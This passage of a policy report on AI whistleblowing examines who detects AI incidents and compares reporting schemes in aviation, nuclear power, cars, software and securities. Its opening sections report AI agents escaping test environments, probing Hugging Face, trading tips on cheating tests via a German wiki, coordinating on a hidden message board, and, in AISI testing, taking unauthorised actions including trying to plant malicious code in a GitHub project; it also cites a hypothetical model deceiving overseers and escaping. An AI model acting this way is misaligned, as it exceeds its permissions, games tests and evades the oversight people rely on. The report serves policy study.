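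OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but described their tasks as benign. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees had not realised its AI was responsible until the group found it. If so, outsiders discovered activity by OpenAI's models that no insider could have reported.

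The agents that Nightingale had already linked to OpenAI had been using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site, to swap tips on cheating in their tests. According to a timeline on Willison's website, they began posting on 24 May, and a human moderator removed the posts as spam on 2 June. That was a reasonable judgment given what the moderator could see. The detection formula for a large workforce counts people who know about a violation, so it would not include this moderator, who saw one without recognizing it.

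The agents made more than 15,000 edits before they stopped. About half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which is weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, which is better evidence. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

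After critics attacked OpenAI for its silence, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from the company, but would not say when. Outsiders can show that a company did not tell the public about an incident, but the company may still have reported it privately.

After these discoveries, volunteers began searching the web for more traces. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes traces on a chemistry teacher's wiki and in Vanderbilt University's public traffic statistics, which recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single page. One group of volunteers said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. But *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) cautions that most of the finds were small and many had not been independently confirmed.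 It adds that the volunteers could mostly read the messages but not tell who ran the agents.

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, used his own AI agent to search for odd names and repeated phrases from the known cases. The method is sensible, but it is best at finding more of what people already suspect. It might miss a developer whose agents gave themselves less revealing names, much as the satellite analysts in the Princeton workshop's account overlooked countries that nobody had accused.

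### The maintainer who refused the code

In another case, the person who stopped the harm had even less need to know its source. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

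In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, where anyone can read the project's code and propose changes. A GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious, according to The Record, and a human maintainer refused to accept it. AISI noticed separately when its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, Scientific American reported.

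The maintainer could judge the code well enough to protect the project without knowing that an AI agent had written it, but a useful report about an AI model would have required more information. Maintainers of popular software turn down bad code from strangers fairly often, and few would think of telling an AI regulator. AISI could connect the code to a particular model and count how often such incidents occurred because it was running the test.

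### Buildings, electricity and chips

The electrician in case C has more ordinary evidence. A large data centre needs land, a grid connection, cooling equipment and deliveries, so builders, drivers, power company staff and neighbours can all learn that it exists. In many places, planning applications are also public.

Electrical capacity sets a rough limit on how much computing a site can do. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a building with a 100-megawatt supply could run about 70,000 of them. If the operator has declared only 10,000, an electrician who knows the size of the supply has found a discrepancy that deserves an explanation.

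A large power supply may have an innocent explanation. The operator may plan to expand, or the supply may exceed what the building will ever use. Even a building full of chips may be answering customers' questions with an existing model instead of training a new one, and its owner may rent the machines to several companies. Outsiders can use physical evidence to show that a site could train a frontier model, but to find out whether it does, they need access to the machines or to the people who run them.

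Small sites are hardly visible from outside. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring for anyone with more than sixteen H100s, but sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars, so neighbours would not notice them.

Suppliers may notice things that neighbours cannot. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, suggest that informants could help the United States enforce its export controls on AI chips, which smugglers have been taking into China. A reseller or freight agent might notice that a buyer's address does not exist or that a shipment has changed destination. Such evidence can prove where the chips went next, but probably not where they ended up or how anyone used them.

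### What third-party workers see under contract

External evaluators can see versions of a model that are not available to users. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither of the models AISI tested was commercially available in the configuration it used. OpenAI's model, for example, had its cyber safeguards switched off. Evaluators can therefore find abilities that the safeguards normally hide, but they cannot assume that an ordinary user could reach those abilities.

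Some third-party workers also see internal records. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate. The researchers spent six days reconstructing the events, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents had found one another on a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, numbers that nobody could have obtained from public web pages.

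But OpenAI set the terms of the investigators' access. They could examine roughly the week of the breach, but not a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend entirely on the company's discretion for their access and want to stay on good terms with it. Third-party workers can have firsthand knowledge of what their contract covers without knowing what happens elsewhere in the company.

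Testing firms may have their own mistakes to hide. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* says that several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have blamed a misconfiguration by their testing partner, Irregular, for letting agents escape their test environments. An employee of a testing firm who reports such an escape exposes their employer as well as the developer.

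Most contractors see much less than evaluators do. Those who write or grade training examples, for instance, can tell what a model is supposed to learn, but may not know which model it is or which developer will use their work.

### What only insiders see

People outside a developer largely cannot see its training runs, unpublished test results or internal use of models. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical emergency that consists almost entirely of such hidden activity. A developer uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research about tenfold. Tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, and the safety team fears that it may escape the company's network, but the company continues because of competition.

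Users of the company's older products wouldn't notice any of this. A few employees in the scenario are alarmed enough to make good whistleblowers, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend that a government agency regularly interview developers' employees, that at least one hotline have staff who understand AI emergencies, and that auditors work inside the companies.

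The events of 2026 were less dramatic, but they allow a comparison between OpenAI's chronology, as Infobae summarised it, and what people outside the company saw or later found. The table below combines the two. Researchers think the agents on the wiki were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face, so the entries do not all belong to one chain of events.

| Date in 2026 | Events inside OpenAI | Traces outside OpenAI |
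|---|---|---|
| 11–13 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for help | RubyGems suspends sign-ups; agents misuse two Hugging Face users' accounts |
| 24 May–2 June | An agent gains unauthorised internet access | Posts appear on DseWiki and a moderator deletes them as spam |
| 16–26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on an internal service | Agents make about 13,000 edits to DseWiki, then stop |
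| 4–8 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes its tests | None known |
| 16–21 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity on the 19th and links it to Hugging Face on the 20th | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion on the 16th |
| September | OpenAI confirms the wiki and RubyGems incidents | Researchers publish evidence on the wiki, RubyGems and the May activity at Hugging Face |

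The outage of 4 July was probably the best chance to prevent what followed, and only people at OpenAI could have acted on it. But traces were visible outside the company from 11 May, two months before the main attack. Wiedermann-Möller, who found the evidence of the May activity at Hugging Face, argues that catching it then could have prevented the July breach. But at the time, the operators of RubyGems, a wiki moderator and two account holders each had at most one piece of evidence and no reason to exchange information with the others.

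### Who detects wrongdoing

Most studies of who exposes wrongdoing concern industries other than AI. Beri and Baker built their dataset with AI policy in mind, but all of its cases are older than today's large models. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the US-based Government Accountability Project and the other on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent one and a half to three hours on each case, recording 58 details from interviews, news reports and academic work.

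Between 90 and 93 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders. The exact share is uncertain because nobody knows whether the source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies, worked for the law firm concerned. The two definite outsiders were Harry Markopolos, who reported Madoff, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric.

Four of the 30 sought anonymity. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least 13 per cent received death threats. At least 90 per cent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, whereas few of the outsiders in this year's AI cases did when they first saw it.

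Beri and Baker acknowledge the dataset's limits. It contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how they differ from people who failed or kept silent. It also favours famous cases, and anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, so the true share who want anonymity is probably higher than 13 per cent. The dataset is also small, so even if the lists were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, 27 insiders out of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent.

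The lists have another bias that matters more for community members. Many people use "whistleblower" only for members of an organisation, as the textbook definition does. Anyone who compiles a list with that meaning in mind will leave out most outsiders, however much they detected. The 90 per cent figure therefore partly reflects how people define the word. Beri and Baker describe their result as compatible with the SEC's finding that 62 per cent of its whistleblowers were insiders, but that finding implies that more than a third were outsiders, compared with about a tenth of the famous whistleblowers. The SEC's programme accepts tips from outsiders and rewards them, which may explain some of the gap.

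Studies that start from cases of fraud rather than from whistleblowers also find more outsiders among those who exposed wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group dominated, with employees exposing about 17 per cent of the cases and the media and industry regulators about 13 per cent each.

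The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about frauds they have investigated. In the 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations*, 43 per cent of the frauds were discovered through a tip. Roughly half of the tips came from employees and about a third from customers and suppliers.

### Why fraud figures may not carry over to AI

That last figure is encouraging for community reporting, but the association studies fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for, such as a manager taking bribes from suppliers. A customer who reports the manager is helping the company, which will usually be grateful. An AI developer is likely to be less welcoming to someone who reports its own conduct.

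Fraud also has victims who can count their losses. Suppliers and customers hold records of payments and deliveries that should match the company's. A dangerous model that nobody has misused yet has no victims, and if a thief copies its weights, the public may never see a sign of it. Insiders could well provide a larger share of the useful reports about such dangers than they do about fraud.

For released models it could be much lower. Anyone with an account can put thousands of questions to a model, whereas shareholders cannot run experiments on a company's financial records. AI agents also interact with so many other systems that strangers may come across the evidence without looking for it. Fraud statistics don't include people like the volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents across the web.

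These figures cover only wrongdoing that somebody eventually exposed, and nobody knows how much went undetected. They also count a case as wrongdoing only if it broke a rule or caused a scandal, while many AI risks do neither. The fraud figures are a good reason not to ignore customers and suppliers, but a poor basis for predicting what proportion of AI dangers outsiders will find. That proportion probably depends more on whether the model is available outside the developer.

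## Reporting schemes in other industries

Regulators in several older industries already take reports from people outside the companies they oversee. None of their schemes is a close match for AI, but each provides experience with a decision that designers of an AI scheme would face, such as who should receive reports, whether to protect outsiders as well as employees, or whether to pay for information.

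### Aviation: a recipient that cannot punish

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, and everyone on board died. A United Airlines crew had come close to the same accident in October. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the warning stayed within the company. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes a different account from Linda Connell, who later ran the reporting scheme that grew out of the crash. She said the airline did tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

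The FAA, which regulates American aviation, opened its own reporting programme in May 1975 but had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA also recognised that its power to punish would deter people from reporting. It asked NASA to take over, and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding since April 1976.

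Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and other aviation workers can report to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In return, the FAA waives the penalty for a reporter's own violation, though it may still find that the violation took place. The violation must have been accidental and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must have no violations on record for the previous five years and must send the report within ten days.

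Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may call the reporter for details. They then remove everything that identifies the reporter, send back the part of the form with the name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original. If the report describes a continuing hazard, they alert whoever can fix it.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Most of the successes it lists are small. For example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. These numbers don't show how many accidents the scheme has prevented, but they do show that people use it. Even in its early days, it received about 400 reports a month.

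According to AOPA, the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on much stronger immunity at the same time, so the change of recipient may not explain all of the improvement.

The bargain is more useful to people reporting their own mistakes than to people accusing others. A tester whose mistake let an AI agent escape might gladly accept it. The contractor in case B, who wants to report that a developer left out test results, has done nothing wrong, and a regulator's waiver would not stop the developer from dropping the testing firm. Confidentiality might help, but only if enough people knew about the missing results to make the source hard to guess.

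NASA has no authority to correct the problems reported to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, showed the limits of collecting information. In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, Bedford conceded that there had been warning signals and that the failure was in not acting on the data. He was speaking of safety data in general and did not single out the ASRS.

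### Nuclear power: a public channel and a law for workers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts reports directly from anyone, including engineers and people who live near a nuclear site. Its allegation programme covers claims that something about a nuclear activity it regulates is improper or inadequate, and the reporter does not have to prove them. A board of NRC staff decides whether to inspect the site, open an investigation or ask the operator for an explanation, and the NRC later writes to the reporter with the result. Asking the operator takes little effort, but the operator may then work out who complained.

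Legal protection is narrower. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear industry employers to dismiss or otherwise punish workers for raising safety concerns. It covers employees of plant operators, contractors and subcontractors. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't give anyone their job back, but it can fine a company for retaliation.

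Section 211 does not protect a nuclear power station's neighbours, but this gap is less serious because the operator has few ways to retaliate against them. An AI developer has more ways to retaliate against outsiders, such as closing a researcher's account. Copying the nuclear model would therefore leave the researcher in case A exposed, though it would suit the contractor in case B much better.

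An open reporting channel does not guarantee that anyone will act. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, found that one of its reactors was moving hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than its licence allowed. Time magazine put him on its cover in March 1996 and reported that the NRC had known about the practice for years. The station's three reactors shut down, and one never restarted. In 1997 the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million for a long list of violations. The licence had always made it possible to identify the violation precisely, but the regulator enforced it only under pressure from Galatis and a good deal of publicity.

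### Cars: outside measurements and a reward for insiders

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is probably the best precedent for case A, since the people who exposed it had no inside information. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, up to about 35 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

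The researchers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of fraud, because they didn't know why the emissions were so high. Regulators in California and at the federal Environmental Protection Agency spent more than a year demanding an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but further tests showed that the problem remained. The company admitted the real cause in September 2015, only after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models. Its software recognised laboratory tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

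The researchers could do the first part of this alone because they had a numerical limit to compare their measurements with, but they needed the regulators for the rest. They also had an advantage over AI researchers, because Volkswagen could not tell who was driving its cars. Questions to a hosted model pass through the developer's own computers, so a developer could in principle recognise a tester's account and treat it differently.

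In December 2015, Congress created a reward for reports on vehicle safety. It pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects, if those penalties exceed $1 million. Only employees and contractors of car makers, parts suppliers and dealerships are eligible, so the West Virginia researchers could not have claimed it even if they had discovered a safety defect rather than an emissions problem.

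The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made its first whistleblower award in November 2021, giving more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer. In 2016 he had reported that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. His award was 30 per cent of the $81 million that the two companies had paid in cash. Hyundai had dismissed him, and he had waited five years for the money. A reward can compensate a whistleblower for a lost career, but it does not provide income during the wait.

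### Software: from lawsuits to bounties

In software security, outsiders became accepted reporters largely without a regulator. Companies used to treat people who found flaws in their products as a nuisance, and sometimes took them to court. In 2005 the network equipment maker Cisco sued the researcher Michael Lynn after he gave a conference talk about a flaw in its routers. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order to stop three students from presenting weaknesses in its ticketing system.

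Researchers and companies gradually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher privately reports a flaw to the maker and publishes it after an agreed time. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and makers, normally allows 45 days, and Google's security team Project Zero allows 90. This gives the maker time to protect its customers but prevents it from delaying indefinitely.

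Many companies have offered bug bounties, which are payments for valid reports of flaws. Netscape launched an early one in 1995, and Google and Facebook followed in 2010 and 2011. In 2016 the US Department of Defense invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 valid flaws, for which the department paid about $75,000. A bounty usually comes with written permission to test certain systems in certain ways, which may matter more to a researcher than the money.

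The arrangement still fails when the organisation is embarrassed or the rules are unclear. In 2021 a newspaper reporter found that a Missouri state website exposed teachers' social security numbers. He told the state and held back his story until it had fixed the problem. The governor called him a hacker and demanded his prosecution, but the local prosecutor declined to bring charges.

Bounties can also attract bad reports. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bounty at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained of worthless reports written with AI and said fewer than 5 per cent of reports in 2025 were genuine. Ending the bounty was a reasonable way for a small volunteer team to protect its time, but honest researchers also lost their payments.

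Coordinated disclosure works best when everyone agrees that a flaw exists and the maker can fix it. An AI developer may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from a model, and if it has published the weights, it can't take back the copies. Publishing details of the flaw after 90 days would then do more harm than good. The developer may also deny that there is anything to fix, and no third party has the authority to settle the dispute.

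### Securities: tips from anyone

The SEC regulates US securities markets and runs the largest reward scheme open to outsiders. Congress created the scheme in 2010, after the financial crisis. Anyone who submits a written report of a possible securities law violation counts as a whistleblower, including investors, competitors and people who simply watch the market.

The SEC received about 26,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026 and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). This was a recovery from the previous year, when it awarded about $60 million to 48 people. However, Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, sees no return to the very large awards of earlier years. Smoak writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in generous awards.

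The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) shows that about 38 per cent of the people who received awards under the scheme, or roughly 18 out of 47, were outsiders, meaning anyone outside the organisation that broke the law. This group includes some people who would count as third-party workers in AI. The following year's report doesn't give this breakdown.

The SEC can also pay people who have no secret information. A tip must be original, but it may rest on "independent analysis", which means examining information that may be public and revealing something not generally known. Ten of the 47 recipients relied at least partly on such analysis. In one case, analysis by joint whistleblowers prompted the SEC to open an investigation, and another person with direct knowledge then pointed out an additional problem, which increased the penalties. The Midas Project's comparison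 of OpenAI's safety framework with its release of a coding model is this kind of analysis, though nobody has offered a reward for it.

SEC rules forbid anyone to impede a person from reporting to the agency, whether or not that person is an employee. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million because its settlements with hundreds of clients restricted what they could tell the SEC. A similar rule in an AI law could stop developers from using terms of service to silence users, though it would not by itself stop them from closing users' accounts.

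### Markopolos and the limits of an open channel

The case of Harry Markopolos shows what can happen when an outsider is right but has no standing. His employer, a Boston investment firm, asked him to match Bernard Madoff's remarkably steady returns, and he concluded that nobody could do so honestly. Madoff claimed to protect his investments with options, contracts that limit losses when share prices fall, but there were not enough options on the market to cover the amount he managed. Madoff also reported only seven losing months in fourteen and a half years.

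Markopolos first wrote to the SEC in 2000. He kept writing, and in 2005 he sent a long memorandum whose title called Madoff's fund a fraud. Madoff was arrested in December 2008 after he confessed to his sons, not because of anything the SEC had found.

The SEC's inspector general investigated the failure in 2009. The agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had opened several inquiries, but its staff never checked with an independent party whether he had made the trades he claimed. Some of them had discounted Markopolos because he was neither an employee of Madoff nor an investor. This was a poor reason, because his argument relied on public figures that the staff could have checked without trusting him.

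Markopolos reported Madoff without a reward, although his case is sometimes used to argue for them. The SEC could not then pay for a tip like his, because its old programme covered only insider trading. He needed a reader who understood options and was willing to ask Madoff for proof, but he did not get one. An AI office could mishandle a technically difficult report from somebody it has never heard of in the same way.

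### What insiders' documents added

In two more recent cases, insiders supplied evidence that outsiders usually cannot. Theranos claimed that it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Doctors and patients saw results that made no sense, but these could have been ordinary laboratory mistakes. Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, knew that the company's own machines failed quality checks and that it ran many of its tests on other manufacturers' equipment. Shultz became a source for the Wall Street Journal, and in 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that inspects laboratories. Its inspectors found problems serious enough to put patients in immediate danger. Shultz's family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on lawyers when Theranos pursued him.

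Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal and Congress and filed complaints with the SEC. Researchers had long argued that Instagram, which Facebook owns, might harm some teenagers, and the documents showed that Facebook's own researchers had found signs of this. In one internal study, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The figure proves that the company knew of the concern, though not that Instagram caused the harm.

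Haugen had to present her evidence as securities fraud, arguing that Facebook had misled its investors, because no American regulator was responsible for the effects of social media on teenagers. An AI whistleblower could try the same route if the developer has investors, but it applies only where somebody has told them something false, so it does not cover a company that openly takes a terrible risk.

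### How the SEC calculates rewards

When the SEC obtains more than $1 million in penalties, it pays qualifying whistleblowers a total of 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects. It presumes an award of the full 30 per cent if that would be $5 million or less and the whistleblower has done nothing to count against them. The SEC applied this presumption to about 90 per cent of eligible cases in 2024. If it collected $4 million, for example, the award would normally be $1.2 million.

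For larger sums, the SEC considers how significant the information was, how much the whistleblower helped afterwards and how important it was to deter that kind of violation. It may pay more to whistleblowers who first used their company's internal reporting system, and less to those who took part in the wrongdoing, waited too long to report or obstructed that system. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC reduced eight awards that year for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

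The SEC pays whistleblower awards from a fund of penalties collected from wrongdoers, so it can't pay until a wrongdoer has paid. One whistleblower who had saved SEC staff a great deal of time won an award in 2025 but received nothing at that point because the SEC hadn't collected any money. Future awards also depend on how actively the SEC enforces the law. Legal 500 reports 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, about 24 per cent fewer than the year before.

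The formula would work badly with today's AI laws. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a single maximum fine would not exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without the threshold, a 30 per cent reward would be $300,000, less than a fifth of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers should receive more than 10 to 30 per cent unless the fines are very large, because employees of leading developers may be giving up exceptionally well-paid careers. But they would not let the reward exceed the fine, because a company and a whistleblower could otherwise arrange a violation together and split the difference.

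### Do rewards produce more and better tips?

The best real-world evidence on rewards comes from comparing industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds they studied in health care, but 14 per cent in other industries. Fraud in health care often cheats government insurance programmes, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose such fraud keep a share of the money recovered. The difference is large, and it does not just reflect baseless reports, because the cases had already proved serious enough to become public. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and employees there may find fraud easier to recognise.

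A review of experiments by Wallmeier (2023), cited by Beri and Baker, also found that financial rewards make people more likely to report. Money seems to have partly motivated 27 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's own sample, although only four had used a legal procedure that could have paid them.

The number of tips the SEC receives is weaker evidence than it looks, because two people send so many of them. They sent roughly 12,000 of the 27,000 or so tips received in fiscal 2025, and over 14,000 the year before. According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, the total without them was about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024. Subtracting their tips from the 2025 total leaves around 15,000, an increase in a year when awards fell from $255 million to $60 million.

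So tips can rise while payments fall. People may respond slowly to changes in awards, or may be responding to something else. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblowers' lawyers said AI was producing a surge of tips.

A better measure is how often tips contribute to inquiries or enforcement. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which runs a similar scheme for futures markets, says whistleblowers are involved in about 42 per cent of its enforcement matters, according to Law360's *A Look At SEC, CFTC's Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024). Of the 47 people who received SEC awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had prompted a new inquiry and 20 had contributed to one already under way. These figures show that tips are useful to a regulator that pays for them, but not how many of the same people would have come forward without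 payment.

Some critics worry that financial rewards displace moral motives. At least 87 per cent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and such people might dislike being seen as bounty hunters. Wallmeier found conflicting experimental evidence on whether rewards displace moral motives. A study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) is mildly reassuring. People who stood to receive 15 to 25 per cent of the sums recovered still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although they were unlikely to admit to acting out of greed.

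### False tips and late tips

The most common objection is that rewards invite false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a rule and faces a fine of S if it is caught. The regulator fines guilty companies with probability d and, because it sometimes believes false reports, fines innocent ones with probability f. A company that breaks the rule can expect G − dS, and one that obeys it can expect −fS. Obeying therefore pays only if

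(d − f)S > G.

Suppose a company would gain $30 million by breaking a rule, the fine is $100 million and the regulator catches 40 per cent of violators. If the regulator wrongly fines 1 per cent of innocent companies, breaking the rule costs $39 million more in expected fines than obeying it, so a company that cares only about money will obey. If it wrongly fines 15 per cent, the difference falls to $25 million, which is less than the gain, and the same company will break the rule. False reports don't change this calculation as long as the regulator recognises them as false.

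But recognising them takes work, which the formula leaves out. If two people can supply nearly half of the SEC's tips, staff have to process those tips while better reports wait. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. This penalises people who claim awards they haven't earned, but does less about people who only submit many tips.

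Late reports are a more serious problem for AI. When the reward is a share of the fine, a whistleblower may gain by letting the violation grow. If waiting a year would raise the likely fine from $10 million to $20 million, someone who expects a 20 per cent award stands to gain $2 million by keeping quiet. But the SEC may cut the award for delay, or a colleague may report first. The risk of a colleague reporting first may be the stronger deterrent, particularly where many people know about the violation.

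Money cannot repair the harm from a delay in reporting that thieves are copying a model's weights, though it can often compensate for a delay that only makes a fraud larger. The ASRS gives a better incentive to report quickly, because a pilot who waits more than ten days loses the immunity.

Rewards may also distort the behaviour of people whose job is to find problems. Beri and Baker suggest excluding auditors from rewards, since they already have good reasons to look for problems. That is sensible if auditors report to the government. But the contractor in case B works for a firm that reports to the developer, so excluding external evaluators would remove an incentive from people who may need it.

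### Paying for tips on smuggled chips

The most developed American proposal to pay for AI-related reports covers the smuggling of AI chips. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. As introduced, it would create a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, and pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from smugglers.

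Smuggling suits this kind of scheme much better than most AI risks do. It is clearly illegal, and the resellers and freight agents who come across it don't need to understand AI. The law also allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, so a $50 million shipment could lead to a fine of $100 million and a reward of $10 million to $30 million.

In practice the smuggler may be a shell company in another country with no assets to seize, so a reward set as a percentage of the money collected would be zero. A fine on an American seller that ignored obvious warnings is easier to collect. Many useful witnesses will also be abroad, and fear may influence them more than money. Beri and Baker suggest offering them S visas, which let foreign informants live in the United States.

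### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who may report | Protection | Recipient | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | People who work in aviation | Confidentiality; limited immunity for own mistakes | NASA | None | Over 2 million reports and 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023 |
| NRC allegation programme | Anyone | Section 211, for workers and contractors' staff only | The regulator | None | Action can be slow, as at Millstone |
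| Volkswagen emissions study | Outside researchers, with no formal scheme | None specific | The public, then regulators | None | $4.3 billion in US penalties |
| Vehicle-safety rewards | Employees and contractors of the industry | Confidentiality; a separate law against dismissal | The regulator | 10–30% of penalties over $1 million | First award, over $24 million, in 2021 |
| Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties | Anyone, within the company's rules | The company's permission | The maker or a coordinator | Varies; often none | Routine at large software companies; legal threats continue |
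| SEC programme | Anyone | Confidentiality; ban on impeding reports; employment protection for staff | The regulator | 10–30% of penalties over $1 million | $158 million to 65 people in fiscal 2026 |

Percentage rewards work only where a regulator can impose large fines for breaking a definite rule. Immunity has the same weakness, since the FAA can waive a penalty only if it could otherwise impose one. Volkswagen's critics relied on a legal limit on nitrogen oxides, and Galatis relied on the terms of a licence. Few such rules exist for AI. The researcher in case A may show that a model gives dangerous answers but be unable to name a rule the developer has broken. The electrician in case C has no violation to report if the law doesn't require the operator to declare the building.

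Other features of these schemes need less government authority. NASA could receive reports and keep names secret without any power to punish airlines, and coordinated disclosure spread through the software industry without a regulator to enforce it. Governments may not always need new AI rules either. Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing authorities could deal with some of the harms that a reporting system reveals. This is most plausible for harms they already regulate, such as fraud or unsafe medical devices, and least plausible for a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

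A government could also pay a fixed sum for valuable information, as Szilard proposed for reports of secret weapons, instead of tying the reward to a fine. Software companies already pay for reports of flaws this way, and they pay more for severe ones. They can grade flaws because the profession broadly agrees on what makes one severe, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about dangerous models.

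## Whom whistleblower law protects

Most whistleblower laws are part of employment law. They forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting, so people who have no employer, or who report a company they don't work for, may have little legal protection. Insiders usually have some protection, third-party workers have it in some places, and outsiders have almost none.

### Why the laws depend on employment

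In a typical case, a worker has to show that they made a protected disclosure (a report that the law shields because of what it contained and who received it) and that the employer harmed them partly because of it. If they succeed, a court can order the employer to give them their job back and pay their lost wages. These remedies don't help someone who lives near a data centre but doesn't work there.

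Legislators had good reason to protect employees first, because employees depend on their company for income and owe it confidentiality, which makes them easier to silence than outsiders. But employment law does not protect outsiders if a developer closes their accounts or sues them under hacking laws.

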